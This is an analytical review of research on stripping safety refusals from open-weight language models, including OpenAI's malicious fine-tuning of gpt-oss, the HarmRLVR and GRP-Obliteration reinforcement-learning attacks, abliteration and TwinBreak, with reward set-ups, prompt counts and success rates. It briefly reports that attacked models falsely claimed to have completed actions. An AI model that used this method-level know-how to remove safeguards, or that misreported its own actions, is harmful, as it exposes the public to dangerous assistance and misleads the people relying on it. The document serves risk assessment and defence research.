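Even a model below High could increase the risk if it were much better than anything attackers could already download. The researchers therefore compared gpt-oss-120b with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). After the attack, gpt-oss-120b was generally the strongest in biology, mostly by small margins. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and within the margin of error of all three on the long-form questions. Its lead over all three was statistically significant only on TroubleshootingBench, where the unattacked version also led.

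SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average the attacked model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek.

The comparison with other open models was uneven because OpenAI attacked only its own. An attacker could presumably get more from DeepSeek or Kimi than those models' ordinary scores suggest, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. That error would make a developer more cautious about releasing a model.

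OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this fine-tuning. OpenAI also concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models significantly, because another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model. OpenAI also considers threat models and available safeguards when making such decisions.

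The second conclusion depended partly on timing. The researchers first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the work. OpenAI cites their scores as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. But if each developer measures its model against the latest release by someone else, every release can look like a small step while the general level keeps rising. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach High or beyond this way, without any clear jump, and they advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as what it adds.

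### What the outside reviewers objected to

OpenAI showed an early draft and unpublished details to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI adopted 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked highly urgent. The changes included more training data relevant to a weak area, a new test that the model could not have seen in training, and clearer reporting of whether the model failed because it refused or because it lacked the ability.

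METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and published an account of how OpenAI handled them. It objected mainly that OpenAI had never published clear criteria for High, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that weighs test results along with other considerations. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. METR counted five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth, on criteria for High, as only partly addressed.

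The objection limits what the comparison with o3 can show. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. The decision to rate o3 below High therefore depends on a private judgement that may have relied heavily on one benchmark. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added for this study, partly addresses this, because o3 and gpt-oss score below the experts on that test too.

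One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that the test provided information no other test did and that removing it would leave a major gap. The company also declined to rerun every test with a more elaborate set-up that picks the best of several attempts, since partial trials suggested the gains would be small. A third suggestion was to compare open and closed models after counting every refusal by a closed model as a failure. OpenAI answered that its closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would show little about how they handle malicious requests.

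METR's review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether the thresholds were valid or whether OpenAI should release the model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published text. METR says its conclusions did not change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and final papers.

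The "worst case" is also only the most that one skilled team achieved in a limited time, and a later attacker could do better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete, their set-ups were simple, and most of their tests measured harmless substitutes for dangerous work.

### How the comparison has aged

The finding about refusals still holds in 2026. A July article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, concludes that guardrails can probably be removed from all open-weight models. It calls for developers to test each model's resistance to abliteration before releasing it.

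The findings about capability have become outdated much faster. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models struggled to carry out complex cyber operations from start to finish. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by April 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. It was reassuring that gpt-oss-120b was weaker than o3 when o3 was close to the frontier. That model is still weaker than o3, but the same comparison would be a poor guide to whether a new open-weight model is safe to release. Wallace and colleagues expected something like this. They wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and that safe releases would then probably require new methods, including ways to stop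 users from training a model towards certain tasks.

### Other developers' release tests

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, tested two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, before releasing them, using a framework it credits to OpenAI. It fine-tuned variants of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity tasks. Thinking Machines found that these variants provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Its account gives no scores, so readers can't check the comparison. The company says that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open-weight release, and that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier.

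Meta has assessed the risks of its open-weight models by comparing them with other models, without malicious fine-tuning. Song, Ney and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, concluded that the company's open-weight coding model posed no frontier risks beyond those already present. They left out malicious fine-tuning because they assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. The model card for Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, doesn't describe malicious fine-tuning either. In the copy hosted by the software company Unsloth (*Muse-Glimmer-30B*), Meta rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, partly because it is weaker than larger open models. It scored 37.0% on a virology test, for example, compared with 48.0% for Kimi K3. Meta inferred the cybersecurity rating from that of its own Muse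 Spark, which is generally stronger and had received the same rating.

This reasoning is sound about relative capability, since an attacker has little reason to choose a weaker model when a more capable one is already available and just as easy to modify. The assumption about expertise is harder to defend, because once one person removes a model's refusals and shares the result, everyone else can download it. Transformer counts thousands of such "uncensored" or abliterated models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also points out that testing a model only through its inputs and outputs can't reveal the risks of modifying it, and favours worst-case evaluations that include adversarial fine-tuning.

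## The HarmRLVR experiments with 64 unanswered prompts

OpenAI's test assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend. In October 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported a much smaller attack of the same kind, which they call HarmRLVR. They removed the refusals of five open-weight models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 64 harmful requests and no answers. Their paper appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

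Liu and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of how RLVR can reverse safety training. They credit Rosati and others with showing earlier that other reinforcement-learning methods could do so. The new study adds a direct comparison of GRPO with harmful SFT on the same requests, across several models.

### The models, the judge and the baseline

The 64 requests came from AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark organised around the risks named in regulations and company policies. They covered 16 categories, including security risks, economic harm and criminal activity. The researchers attacked three chat models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and two reasoning models (Qwen3-8B and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason). All but the DeepSeek model had received dedicated safety training.

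During the attack, a Qwen3 model read each request and the sampled response and gave the pair a graded score, which served as the reward. According to Liu and colleagues, this judge was Qwen3-8B, also one of the five targets. A model that refuses a request can still judge whether a response fulfils it. For the SFT baseline, the researchers got answers to the same 64 requests from an uncensored model.

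The researchers tested with 820 requests from two other collections, 520 from AdvBench and 300 from HEx-PHI. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored every response from 1 to 5. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of responses that scored 5.

### Nearly all refusals disappeared under both methods

| Model | ASR before | After harmful SFT | After harmful RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.8% | 84.3% | 96.9% |
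| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6% | 87.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5% | 79.7% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.1% | 84.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 89.7% | 94.1% |
| Average | 8.87% | 85.05% | 96.01% |

Harmful RL had a higher ASR than harmful SFT on every model, by 4 to 15 percentage points. For Llama-3, the gap also held on two other collections of test requests, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Its ASR was 97% on both after RL, against 81.5% and 77% after SFT. *Bait* (2026), a paper on defending against this kind of attack, reports that several concurrent studies also found harmful RL more destructive than harmful SFT.

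On a scale from 1 to 5, the mean harmfulness score rose from 1.65 before training to 4.81 after SFT and 4.94 after RL. The two methods differ by only 0.13 on this scale but by 11 points in ASR, because ASR counts a 4 as a failure, just like a 1.

The two averages together limit how many responses could have been refusals. A response that misses the top score of 5 loses at least one point, and a refusal, which scores 1, loses four. The SFT models missed the top score on about 15% of responses but lost only about 0.19 points per response, so fewer than 2% of their responses can have been outright refusals. For the RL models, the same calculation gives fewer than 1%. Both methods had removed refusal almost completely, and most of the gap in ASR comes from answers that scored somewhat below 5.

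Liu and colleagues report that the weaker answers from the SFT models often included disclaimers or educational caveats alongside harmful content and sometimes avoided answering directly, while the RL models treated the requests as routine questions. The researchers take the caveats as a sign that the SFT models kept some ethical awareness. But SFT copies style as well as content, so the caveats may have come from the uncensored model that wrote the example answers.

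The design also favours RL because the judge that supplied the reward and the evaluator that measured success, though different models, used the same definition of harm and closely matching scales. Harmful RL trained the models towards a top score on that scale, while harmful SFT trained them to copy another model's answers, regardless of how those answers would have scored. Changing the judge made little difference, as ASR on Llama-3 was still 93.7% when DeepSeek-R1 supplied the reward. This rules out a quirk of one judge as the explanation, but RL could still have benefited from training on the test's criteria.

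Liu and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's scores against human ratings of 50 responses, ten at each score. The ratings matched exactly on 43 responses and were within one point on 48. Of the ten responses that GPT-4o-mini scored 5, the human raters also gave nine a 5. This reasonably supports the overall finding, but ten responses are a small sample for judging the distinction between a 4 and a 5, which the comparison with SFT mostly depends on. The raters used the same harmfulness scale and didn't test whether any instructions would work.

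### The effect on ability varied by model

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on three tests of 500 questions each: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, identifying the topics of news stories, and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Average accuracy was 82.0% before training, 78.5% after SFT and 83.3% after RL, though not every model followed this pattern.

| Model | Accuracy before | After harmful SFT | After harmful RL |
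|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.3% | 66.1% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3% | 82.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.9% |

SFT lowered accuracy by 12 and 14 points on the two Llama chat models but barely changed it on the two Qwen models. On the Qwen models and the DeepSeek model, SFT and RL ended within a point of each other. Nearly all of RL's average advantage in accuracy therefore comes from the two Llama models, which are closely related. RL also lowered Llama-3.1's accuracy by almost 6 points, which contradicts the paper's statement that HarmRLVR maintained or exceeded the original models' usefulness throughout.

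The average gain after RL comes from the DeepSeek model, which improved by more than 8 points under both methods. Without it, the average falls slightly, from 83.9% to 83.4%. Training on 64 harmful requests can't have taught a model to classify news stories or do arithmetic. More likely, the training changed how the model presented its answers, and the tests are sensitive to this.

Something similar may have happened in the other direction with Llama-3. After SFT, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.3% to 51.6%, which accounts for most of its overall loss, but on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, it fell only from 29.4% to 28.4%. If SFT had destroyed the model's mathematical ability, both scores should have fallen sharply. Liu and colleagues nevertheless cite the MATH-500 experiment as evidence that harmful SFT significantly degrades reasoning.

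Three further tests used open-ended conversation, which GPT-4o-mini scored from 1 to 10. The average was 7.66 both before training and after SFT, and 7.72 after RL. By this measure, neither attack noticeably reduced the quality of conversation.

These results partly support the prediction from research on forgetting that on-policy training should damage a model less than imitation. Harmful RL did much less damage than SFT in cases where SFT did a lot, but it had almost no room to improve on SFT where SFT did little.

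### Ten prompts and small adapters

The researchers repeated the attack on Llama-3 with between 10 and 314 requests.

| Harmful requests | 10 | 20 | 43 | 64 | 314 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR after harmful RL | 89.1% | 91.4% | 93.9% | 96.9% | 98.2% |

Ten requests without answers produced a higher ASR than 64 requests with answers did under SFT (84.3%). Using 31 times as many requests raised the ASR by only 9 points. As in the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the change extended to hundreds of requests the model had never seen.

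The attacker has to collect very few requests, but the model still trains on a large set of scored examples because it writes new responses on every pass. The RL runs also made several times as many passes through the requests as the SFT runs, although the researchers evaluated each method at its most effective point.

A second experiment limited how much of the model the attacker could change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. For a weight matrix *W*, the adapted model uses

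$$W' = W + BA,$$

where *B* and *A* are thin matrices with far fewer entries than *W*. This reduces the cost of training, and attackers who use SFT often choose it for that reason.

| Training | ASR, harmful SFT | ASR, harmful RL | Accuracy, harmful SFT | Accuracy, harmful RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.05% | 96.01% | 78.5% | 83.3% |
| Adapter only | 64.26% | 95.07% | 72.5% | 76.1% |

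With adapters, the ASR of harmful SFT fell by 21 points and that of harmful RL by one, so the gap between them grew from 11 points to 31. One possible reason is that RL requires a smaller change to the model. It raises the probability of responses the model could already produce, and a small adapter may be able to do that but not learn the style and wording of another model's answers. Liu and colleagues' measurements of how far each method shifts the model's output are consistent with this.

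With adapters, though, RL reduced the models' other abilities. Their accuracy fell 6 points below the original average of 82.0%, whereas RL on all the weights had left it slightly higher. The paper doesn't make clear which models the adapter results cover. It says that its follow-up experiments used Llama-3 and Qwen3, but its figures for training all the weights are averages over all five models. If the adapter figures come from fewer models, the comparison between the two rows is only approximate. The comparison between SFT and RL within the adapter row is more reliable.

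### Reasoning as a safeguard

Qwen3-8B can answer with its reasoning switched on or off. The researchers attacked it in both modes, using a reward that depended only on the final answer. ASR reached 91.5% with reasoning off and 69.7% with it on.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model reasons about safety before it answers, and they call this a critical defence mechanism. They also found that this defence could be overcome, and their main result for Qwen3-8B is an attack success rate of 94.1%.

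The 22-point difference shows that reasoning hindered this attack, but it doesn't show that deliberation was the reason. The reward depended only on the answer, while GRPO gives the same advantage to every token, including those in a long chain of reasoning. Liu and colleagues note elsewhere that long deliberation can dilute the reward signal, so training may have been slower with reasoning on, whatever the reasoning was about. The paper also doesn't compare the two modes before the attack, so some of the difference could have existed already.

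Evidence from unmodified models is mixed on how much deliberation contributes to refusal. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 76% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations rarely led to different outcomes.

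Ri and colleagues also compared each model's usual response to a request with reasoning on and off, and found that it stayed the same for at least 70% of requests. When reasoning changed Qwen3-8B's response, it tended to make the model more compliant, whereas one would expect it to make the model less compliant if reasoning were its main protection. However, they used harder test requests than Liu and colleagues did and didn't train the models to comply, so both results can be right. Reasoning could slow an attack on the weights even if it rarely changes the model's response in ordinary use.

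Other work does find a protective effect, but only in some models. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared the two modes across the Qwen3 family. Reasoning made responses riskier in the smallest model and in the largest, which has 235 billion parameters, but it lowered risk and increased refusals in mid-sized models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) argues that a reasoning model could decide to refuse at any point in its chain of thought. The study found that, for some requests, opening sentences with similar meanings led to entirely different outcomes.

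Deliberation may therefore make a model somewhat harder to attack, but it's a weak safeguard against someone who controls the weights. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes one can change the other. Even in the less successful version of the attack, Qwen3-8B gave a fully harmful answer to more than two-thirds of the requests.

### The claim of "reward-driven blindness"

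Liu and colleagues argue more broadly that current alignment techniques are "agnostic to the nature or moral semantics of rewards", which they call reward-driven blindness. In their view, a model trained this way optimises a score without understanding any values behind it, so it can learn harmful as well as helpful behaviour.

This correctly describes the algorithm, but it follows from the advantage formula, which contains only numbers, so no experiment was needed to show it. It is also true of SFT, which imitates whatever answers the dataset contains. The attack as a whole does depend on meaning, because the judge scores whether a response fulfils a request, which requires understanding the request.

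The claim about understanding goes further than the evidence. Liu and colleagues measured ASR and accuracy after training, which can't show whether a model has lost the knowledge that a request is harmful or just no longer acts on it. A model that complies with a harmful request might still recognise that the request is harmful, just as the Qwen3 judge could identify harmful answers.

Another version of the paper makes a stronger claim, that models learn beneficial and harmful behaviour "with equal efficiency", but the group's own results contradict it. When Liu and colleagues reversed the reward, the DeepSeek model learned to refuse but the attacked Llama-3 did not, which the same paper presents as an important asymmetry. The algorithm may work the same way whatever the reward stands for, but the outcome also depends on what the model already tends to do.

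### What "verifiable" means here

The term RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, which replaced the learned reward model of earlier methods with a checking program. For a request *x* and a response *y*, the reward is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is verifiably correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where α is a fixed positive number.

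HarmRLVR reverses this by replacing the program with a model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, distinguishes the two kinds of reward and warns that a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the model being trained can find. The same concern applies to a judge that estimates how harmful a response is.

Liu and colleagues set up their judge to give the same response the same score every time. This makes the reward reproducible, which is useful in an experiment, but the judge can also repeat its mistakes. Many of the test requests can't be verified in the original sense, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. One, for example, asks for a fake news story intended to cause panic.

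The RLVR label makes the attack sound more exact than it is, and "reinforcement learning with a judge model" would describe it better. An attack success rate of 96% is strong evidence that these five models stopped refusing and gave answers that another model rated fully harmful. The study didn't verify how many of those answers would have helped anyone do harm.

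## Removing refusals with a single training prompt

The smallest HarmRLVR run used ten harmful requests, but in February 2026 a group at Microsoft reported that one was enough. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained each of 15 open-weight models on a single request for a fake news article, without an example answer. Afterwards the models complied with most harmful requests of other kinds too. In a blog post about the study, Microsoft calls this surprising because the request is relatively mild and doesn't mention violence, illegal activity or explicit content.

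### Models, reward and tests

The models had 7 to 20 billion parameters and came from six families, including Llama, Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They included both ordinary chat models and reasoning models. Russinovich and colleagues attacked each model twice, once with a set of AdvBench requests and once with the single request. Even with one request, the model learns from many of its own responses, as in HarmRLVR.

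The judge model scored each response on how directly it addressed the request, how harmful it was and how detailed it was. Harm and detail counted only to the extent that the response addressed the request, so a harmful passage on another subject earned little, as did a long explanation of why the request was wrong. The researchers adapted this reward from SEMA, a method for training one model to attack another over several turns of conversation. They also used a KL penalty.

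They tested the attacked models on five collections of harmful requests and six capability benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, everyday reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following. Three evaluators scored the answers to harmful requests. None of them had supplied the reward, so there is less reason than with HarmRLVR to suspect that the attack trained the models to score well with these particular evaluators.

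The attack with the full set has a different weakness, because AdvBench is also one of the five test collections. Russinovich and colleagues say they trained on a held-out split, but they list all 520 AdvBench requests for testing. Some requests may therefore have been used for both training and testing. The effect was probably small, because three models gave similar results when trained instead on requests from StrongREJECT, another test collection.

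### What the averages conceal

Russinovich and colleagues calculate an overall score that penalises attacks for damaging the model. They multiply ASR by retained capability, which is the attacked model's capability scores as a fraction of the original's. For example, one abliterated model in the study had an average ASR of 53% but kept only about 39% of its capability, so its overall score was about 21%.

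| Attack | Models tested | Average overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful RL, full set of requests | 15 | 81% |
| Harmful RL, one request | 15 | 79% |
| Abliteration | 15 | 69% |
| TwinBreak | 10 | 58% |

Training on one request did almost as well as training on the full set, and 10 points better than abliteration. However, the researchers used abliterated models that other people had published, and some of these performed poorly. The two based on 14-billion-parameter Ministral models scored about 24% on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. One of them solved 1.7% of school mathematics problems, compared with 84.8% for the original model. Judging by its name, a third download is based on an older Ministral model than the one in the comparison.

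Without the four Ministral models, abliteration averages about 80%, level with the single-request attack and a few points behind the version trained on the full set. On both Qwen3 models, abliteration did better than either version of harmful RL. The 10-point lead therefore comes mostly from a few bad downloaded models. The reinforcement-learning attack was still more consistent, as it succeeded on every model without a comparable collapse.

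The damaged models also cast doubt on some of the harmfulness scores. After abliteration, the 14-billion-parameter Ministral chat model had an ASR of 85% to 90% on AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, but 0% on Sorry-Bench and 0.8% on StrongREJECT. The first three benchmarks use the classifier Llama Guard 3, while the other two each have their own evaluator. The model couldn't do simple sums or score above chance on a knowledge test, so it is unlikely to have given useful answers to nine-tenths of AdvBench. Llama Guard 3 probably counts some incoherent text as harmful, which makes high scores on those three benchmarks less informative for every method.

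TwinBreak, the fourth attack in the table, also edits a model's weights directly. Krauß, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2025) treat refusal training as something like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger. They compare a model's internal activity on pairs of nearly identical prompts, only one of which is harmful. They then prune, or delete, the weights that seem responsible for the difference, while trying to spare those the model needs for other purposes. They report success rates of 89% to 98% across 16 models from five developers, with little loss of capability.

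The 58% average isn't directly comparable with those rates, because it also reflects lost capability. But in Russinovich and colleagues' runs, TwinBreak also failed on some models. Its ASR on AdvBench was only 7% for Gemma-3-12B, and it left two other models almost unable to do mathematics, with Qwen3-8B falling from 87.6% to 3.6% on school problems. Its overall score on the other seven models was about 75%. Krauß and colleagues found that their method wasn't sensitive to its settings, so either it transfers less reliably than they thought or something went wrong in the replication. Russinovich and colleagues left five models out of the TwinBreak comparison because TwinBreak's public code doesn't support them. This doesn't explain its low average, since the other attacks averaged about 80% or more on the remaining ten.

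The study compares harmful RL only with two methods that edit weights without training. Without a harmful-SFT baseline, it can't show whether reinforcement learning removes refusals more effectively than supervised fine-tuning, or with less damage. HarmRLVR makes that comparison, but on fewer models.

The overall capability score can also hide a loss in instruction-following, because this is only one of six benchmarks and gains on the others can cancel it. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the average score across the 15 models fell from 62.5% to 54.2% after training on one request, but only to 60.4% after training on the full set. The worst case was a DeepSeek model, which dropped from 58.6% to 25.0%. Training on a single kind of task may have made the models worse at adapting to other instructions, although the paper doesn't test this.

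### The attack on gpt-oss-20b

The smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models is a useful test because it refused almost every request on four of the five benchmarks before the attack.

| Benchmark | Released model | RL, full set | RL, one request | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 13.2% | 91.4% | 93.0% | 70.0% |
| AdvBench | 0.2% | 86.2% | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| HarmBench | 0% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
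| JailbreakBench | 0% | 77.0% | 91.0% | 96.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.2% | 60.8% | 45.7% | 18.3% |

Sorry-Bench shows most clearly how far the effect spread, because it sorts its requests into narrow categories. Russinovich and colleagues report results for 44 categories, from insults to terrorism. The released model already answered some requests in the milder categories, including 70% of those for medical advice, but none in many of the others. After training on the fake-news request, the model's ASR was at least 60% in every category and at least 80% in all but three. Each category has only about ten requests, so small differences between categories mean little, but the overall rise from 13% to 93% is far too large to be sampling error.

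Abliteration scored 2 to 5 points higher than the single-request attack on the three benchmarks that use Llama Guard (AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench). The single-request attack scored 23 points higher on Sorry-Bench and 27 points higher on StrongREJECT. The abliterated gpt-oss kept most of its capability, so incoherence doesn't explain its low StrongREJECT score. It may have stopped refusing without giving answers useful enough to score well on the stricter evaluator.

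The single-request attack also did much worse on StrongREJECT, scoring 46%, than on the other four benchmarks, where the model answered more than 90% of requests. StrongREJECT's evaluator scores each answer between 0 and 1, so the 46% appears to be an average score rather than the share of requests that succeeded. Given the results on the other benchmarks, the model probably gave many answers that were only partly responsive or lacked specific content, rather than refusing half the requests. Training on the full set raised the score to 61%.

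The other models show the same gap. Across all 15, the models averaged 89% on AdvBench and 59% on StrongREJECT after training on one request. They averaged 14% on StrongREJECT before the attack, so it still had a large effect. But the results are better evidence that training on one request removes most refusals than that the resulting model answers harmful requests well.

Average capability hardly changed. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge rose by a few points, while the IFEval score fell from 68.8% to 56.2%. Unlike OpenAI's attack on its larger gpt-oss model, the Microsoft study didn't train for dangerous expertise, and its benchmarks measure ordinary skills. It therefore doesn't show how much the smaller model could help with biological or cyber attacks.

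### Why the effect spreads

As with the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the training can't have taught the model the knowledge it uses in its new answers. That leaves the question of why rewarding the model for answering one request makes it answer others that have almost nothing in common with it.

Russinovich and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses safety behaviour shared across many kinds of request, rather than weakening a narrow rule about fake news. They also found shifts in the model's own ratings of harmfulness and in its internal activity related to refusal. Their explanation is plausible because Qi and colleagues had found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a response, and refusals of very different requests often open the same way. If a reward makes the model less likely to open with an apology in one case, the same change to its weights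 could make apologies less likely in other cases.

The study gives full results for only one single-request attack, so the fake-news request could be unusual. The researchers also repeatedly halved the full set of requests for three models, and the attack remained effective down to one request, but they don't compare different single requests. Another request could fail if the model never answered it, because the algorithm would have no compliant response to reinforce.

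Kabir and Tiganj ran a better test of whether the subject of the training matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with harmful RL, using eight requests from a single AIR-Bench category in each run. They did this for six categories: criminal activities, deception, fundamental rights, privacy, security risks, and violence and extremism. They then tested every resulting model on 16 categories.

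Models trained on eight requests from a single category had a mean harmfulness score of about 4.6 out of 5 across the categories and scored only slightly higher on the category they had trained on, so the attack did not teach compliance only within a subject. Training on requests about violence had much the same effect as training on requests about deception. The spread to other categories is therefore unlikely to depend on some peculiarity of the fake-news request, although eight requests from a category are more varied than one.

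The main exception was the model trained on privacy requests, where the effect spread less evenly. Kabir and Tiganj don't explain why. Privacy refusals could be partly separate from other refusals, or those eight requests could have given the model a weaker signal. The result could also be due to chance, because the researchers didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds. In the Microsoft study, the attacked gpt-oss-20b complied with 60% of requests to violate someone's privacy, among its lowest rates for any category. This supports the first explanation only weakly, because the category had about ten requests.

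Research on the internal basis of refusal offers some support for a shared mechanism. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions in a model's activations they needed to control to turn refusal on and off reliably. In both a Llama and a Qwen model, one direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, and adding more helped little. Even five directions weren't enough for general refusals, where an instruction tells the model to decline everything, including harmless questions.

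Refusals can take different internal forms even when a single direction controls them. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 sets of requests that models should decline. The sets covered various harms as well as questions that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Many of the directions differed considerably, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Joad and colleagues describe this as a shared control knob. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

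Removing a direction gave a less uniform result. Removing the safety direction largely eliminated refusals of harmful requests across the safety categories, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, impossible or based on treating the model as human. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending open-weight models, also cites analyses of newer models in which refusal splits into components for particular categories. The shared switch therefore seems a reasonable approximation for safety refusals in the models researchers have examined most, but it may be a poorer one for newer models.

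These studies changed activations directly instead of training the models with a compliance reward. They show that a common control exists, but not that harmful RL works by using it. Kabir and Tiganj found false claims of completed actions in their RL-trained models' output. A change confined to safety refusals wouldn't produce these claims, so the reward may affect more than refusals. The models may have learned a general habit of appearing to do whatever the user asks, which would also explain why the subject of the training requests matters so little.

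Because of this spread, a safety test limited to the subject of the latest fine-tuning could miss most of the damage. Microsoft recommends running safety evaluations alongside capability benchmarks whenever a team adapts a model. It also cautions that the study doesn't show current alignment methods to be ineffective, and says they meaningfully reduce harmful outputs in many deployments.

### An image model behaves differently

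Russinovich and colleagues tried the same approach on an image generator, a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned for safety. Such a model responds to a harmful request with an image that leaves out or tones down the harmful content, rather than declining in words. The model generated several images for each prompt, and a classifier called ImageGuard scored how harmful they were. Training then favoured the images with the highest scores.

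The researchers trained the model on 200 sexual prompts and tested it on prompts it hadn't seen. The share of harmful images in that category rose from 56% to nearly 90%. The increases for violent and disturbing images were smaller and less consistent. Training on ten sexual prompts had a broadly similar effect, whereas an older reinforcement-learning method produced a modest increase with the same ten. Image quality and the match between image and prompt changed little on 1,000 ordinary captions.

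The starting rate was already 56%, which shows that the safety tuning was weak and the attack had much less to undo than in gpt-oss-20b. ImageGuard supplied both the reward and the final score, so some of the increase could come from images that exploit the classifier's mistakes. The text experiments help to avoid this problem by using separate evaluators.

To explain the weak transfer, Russinovich and colleagues suggest that refusal in a text model often works like a switch, and that turning it off gives access to a wide range of abilities learned during pre-training. An image model may have much patchier knowledge of harmful subjects, and safety tuning may have partly suppressed the concepts themselves as well as the model's tendency to draw them. If so, rewarding sexual images can't restore a missing ability to depict a particular kind of violence.

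This fits the principle that reinforcement learning amplifies what a model can already produce, but the experiment doesn't show that missing concepts are the cause. The image model might be able to draw violent scenes but have learned to avoid them separately from sexual ones, leaving no shared mechanism for the training to disable. Comparing its violent images with those of the original Stable Diffusion would help distinguish the two explanations. If the original drew such scenes readily, the model must have had the concept before its safety tuning, but we still wouldn't know whether that tuning erased the concept or only trained the model not to use it.

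## How far reinforcement learning outperforms supervised fine-tuning

In the HarmRLVR experiments, harmful RL had an average ASR 11 points higher than harmful SFT. In *TokenBuncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a larger advantage after accounting for the models' remaining abilities, and say they gave both methods equivalent compute. Kabir and Tiganj also checked whether the harmful answers were valid. Harmful RL did better in both studies, but the size of its advantage depends a good deal on how the researchers ran SFT.

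### Equal time on the same two GPUs

Feng and colleagues, a group led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, compared RL with SFT to show why developers need a defence against harmful RL. They attacked Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B using 4,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public dataset of requests and answers. They trained the SFT models on the dataset's answers and the RL models on rewards from a small harmfulness classifier.

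To match compute, the researchers ran both methods on the same two GPUs for similar lengths of time. Harmful RL took 40, 50 and 55 minutes on the three models, and SFT took 30, 45 and 55. The methods still differed in the number of examples and weight updates, with RL making 100 updates and SFT making 500. The paper gives two sizes for the SFT dataset, 4,000 pairs in the main text and 15,000 in an appendix, but only the smaller number is consistent with 500 updates.

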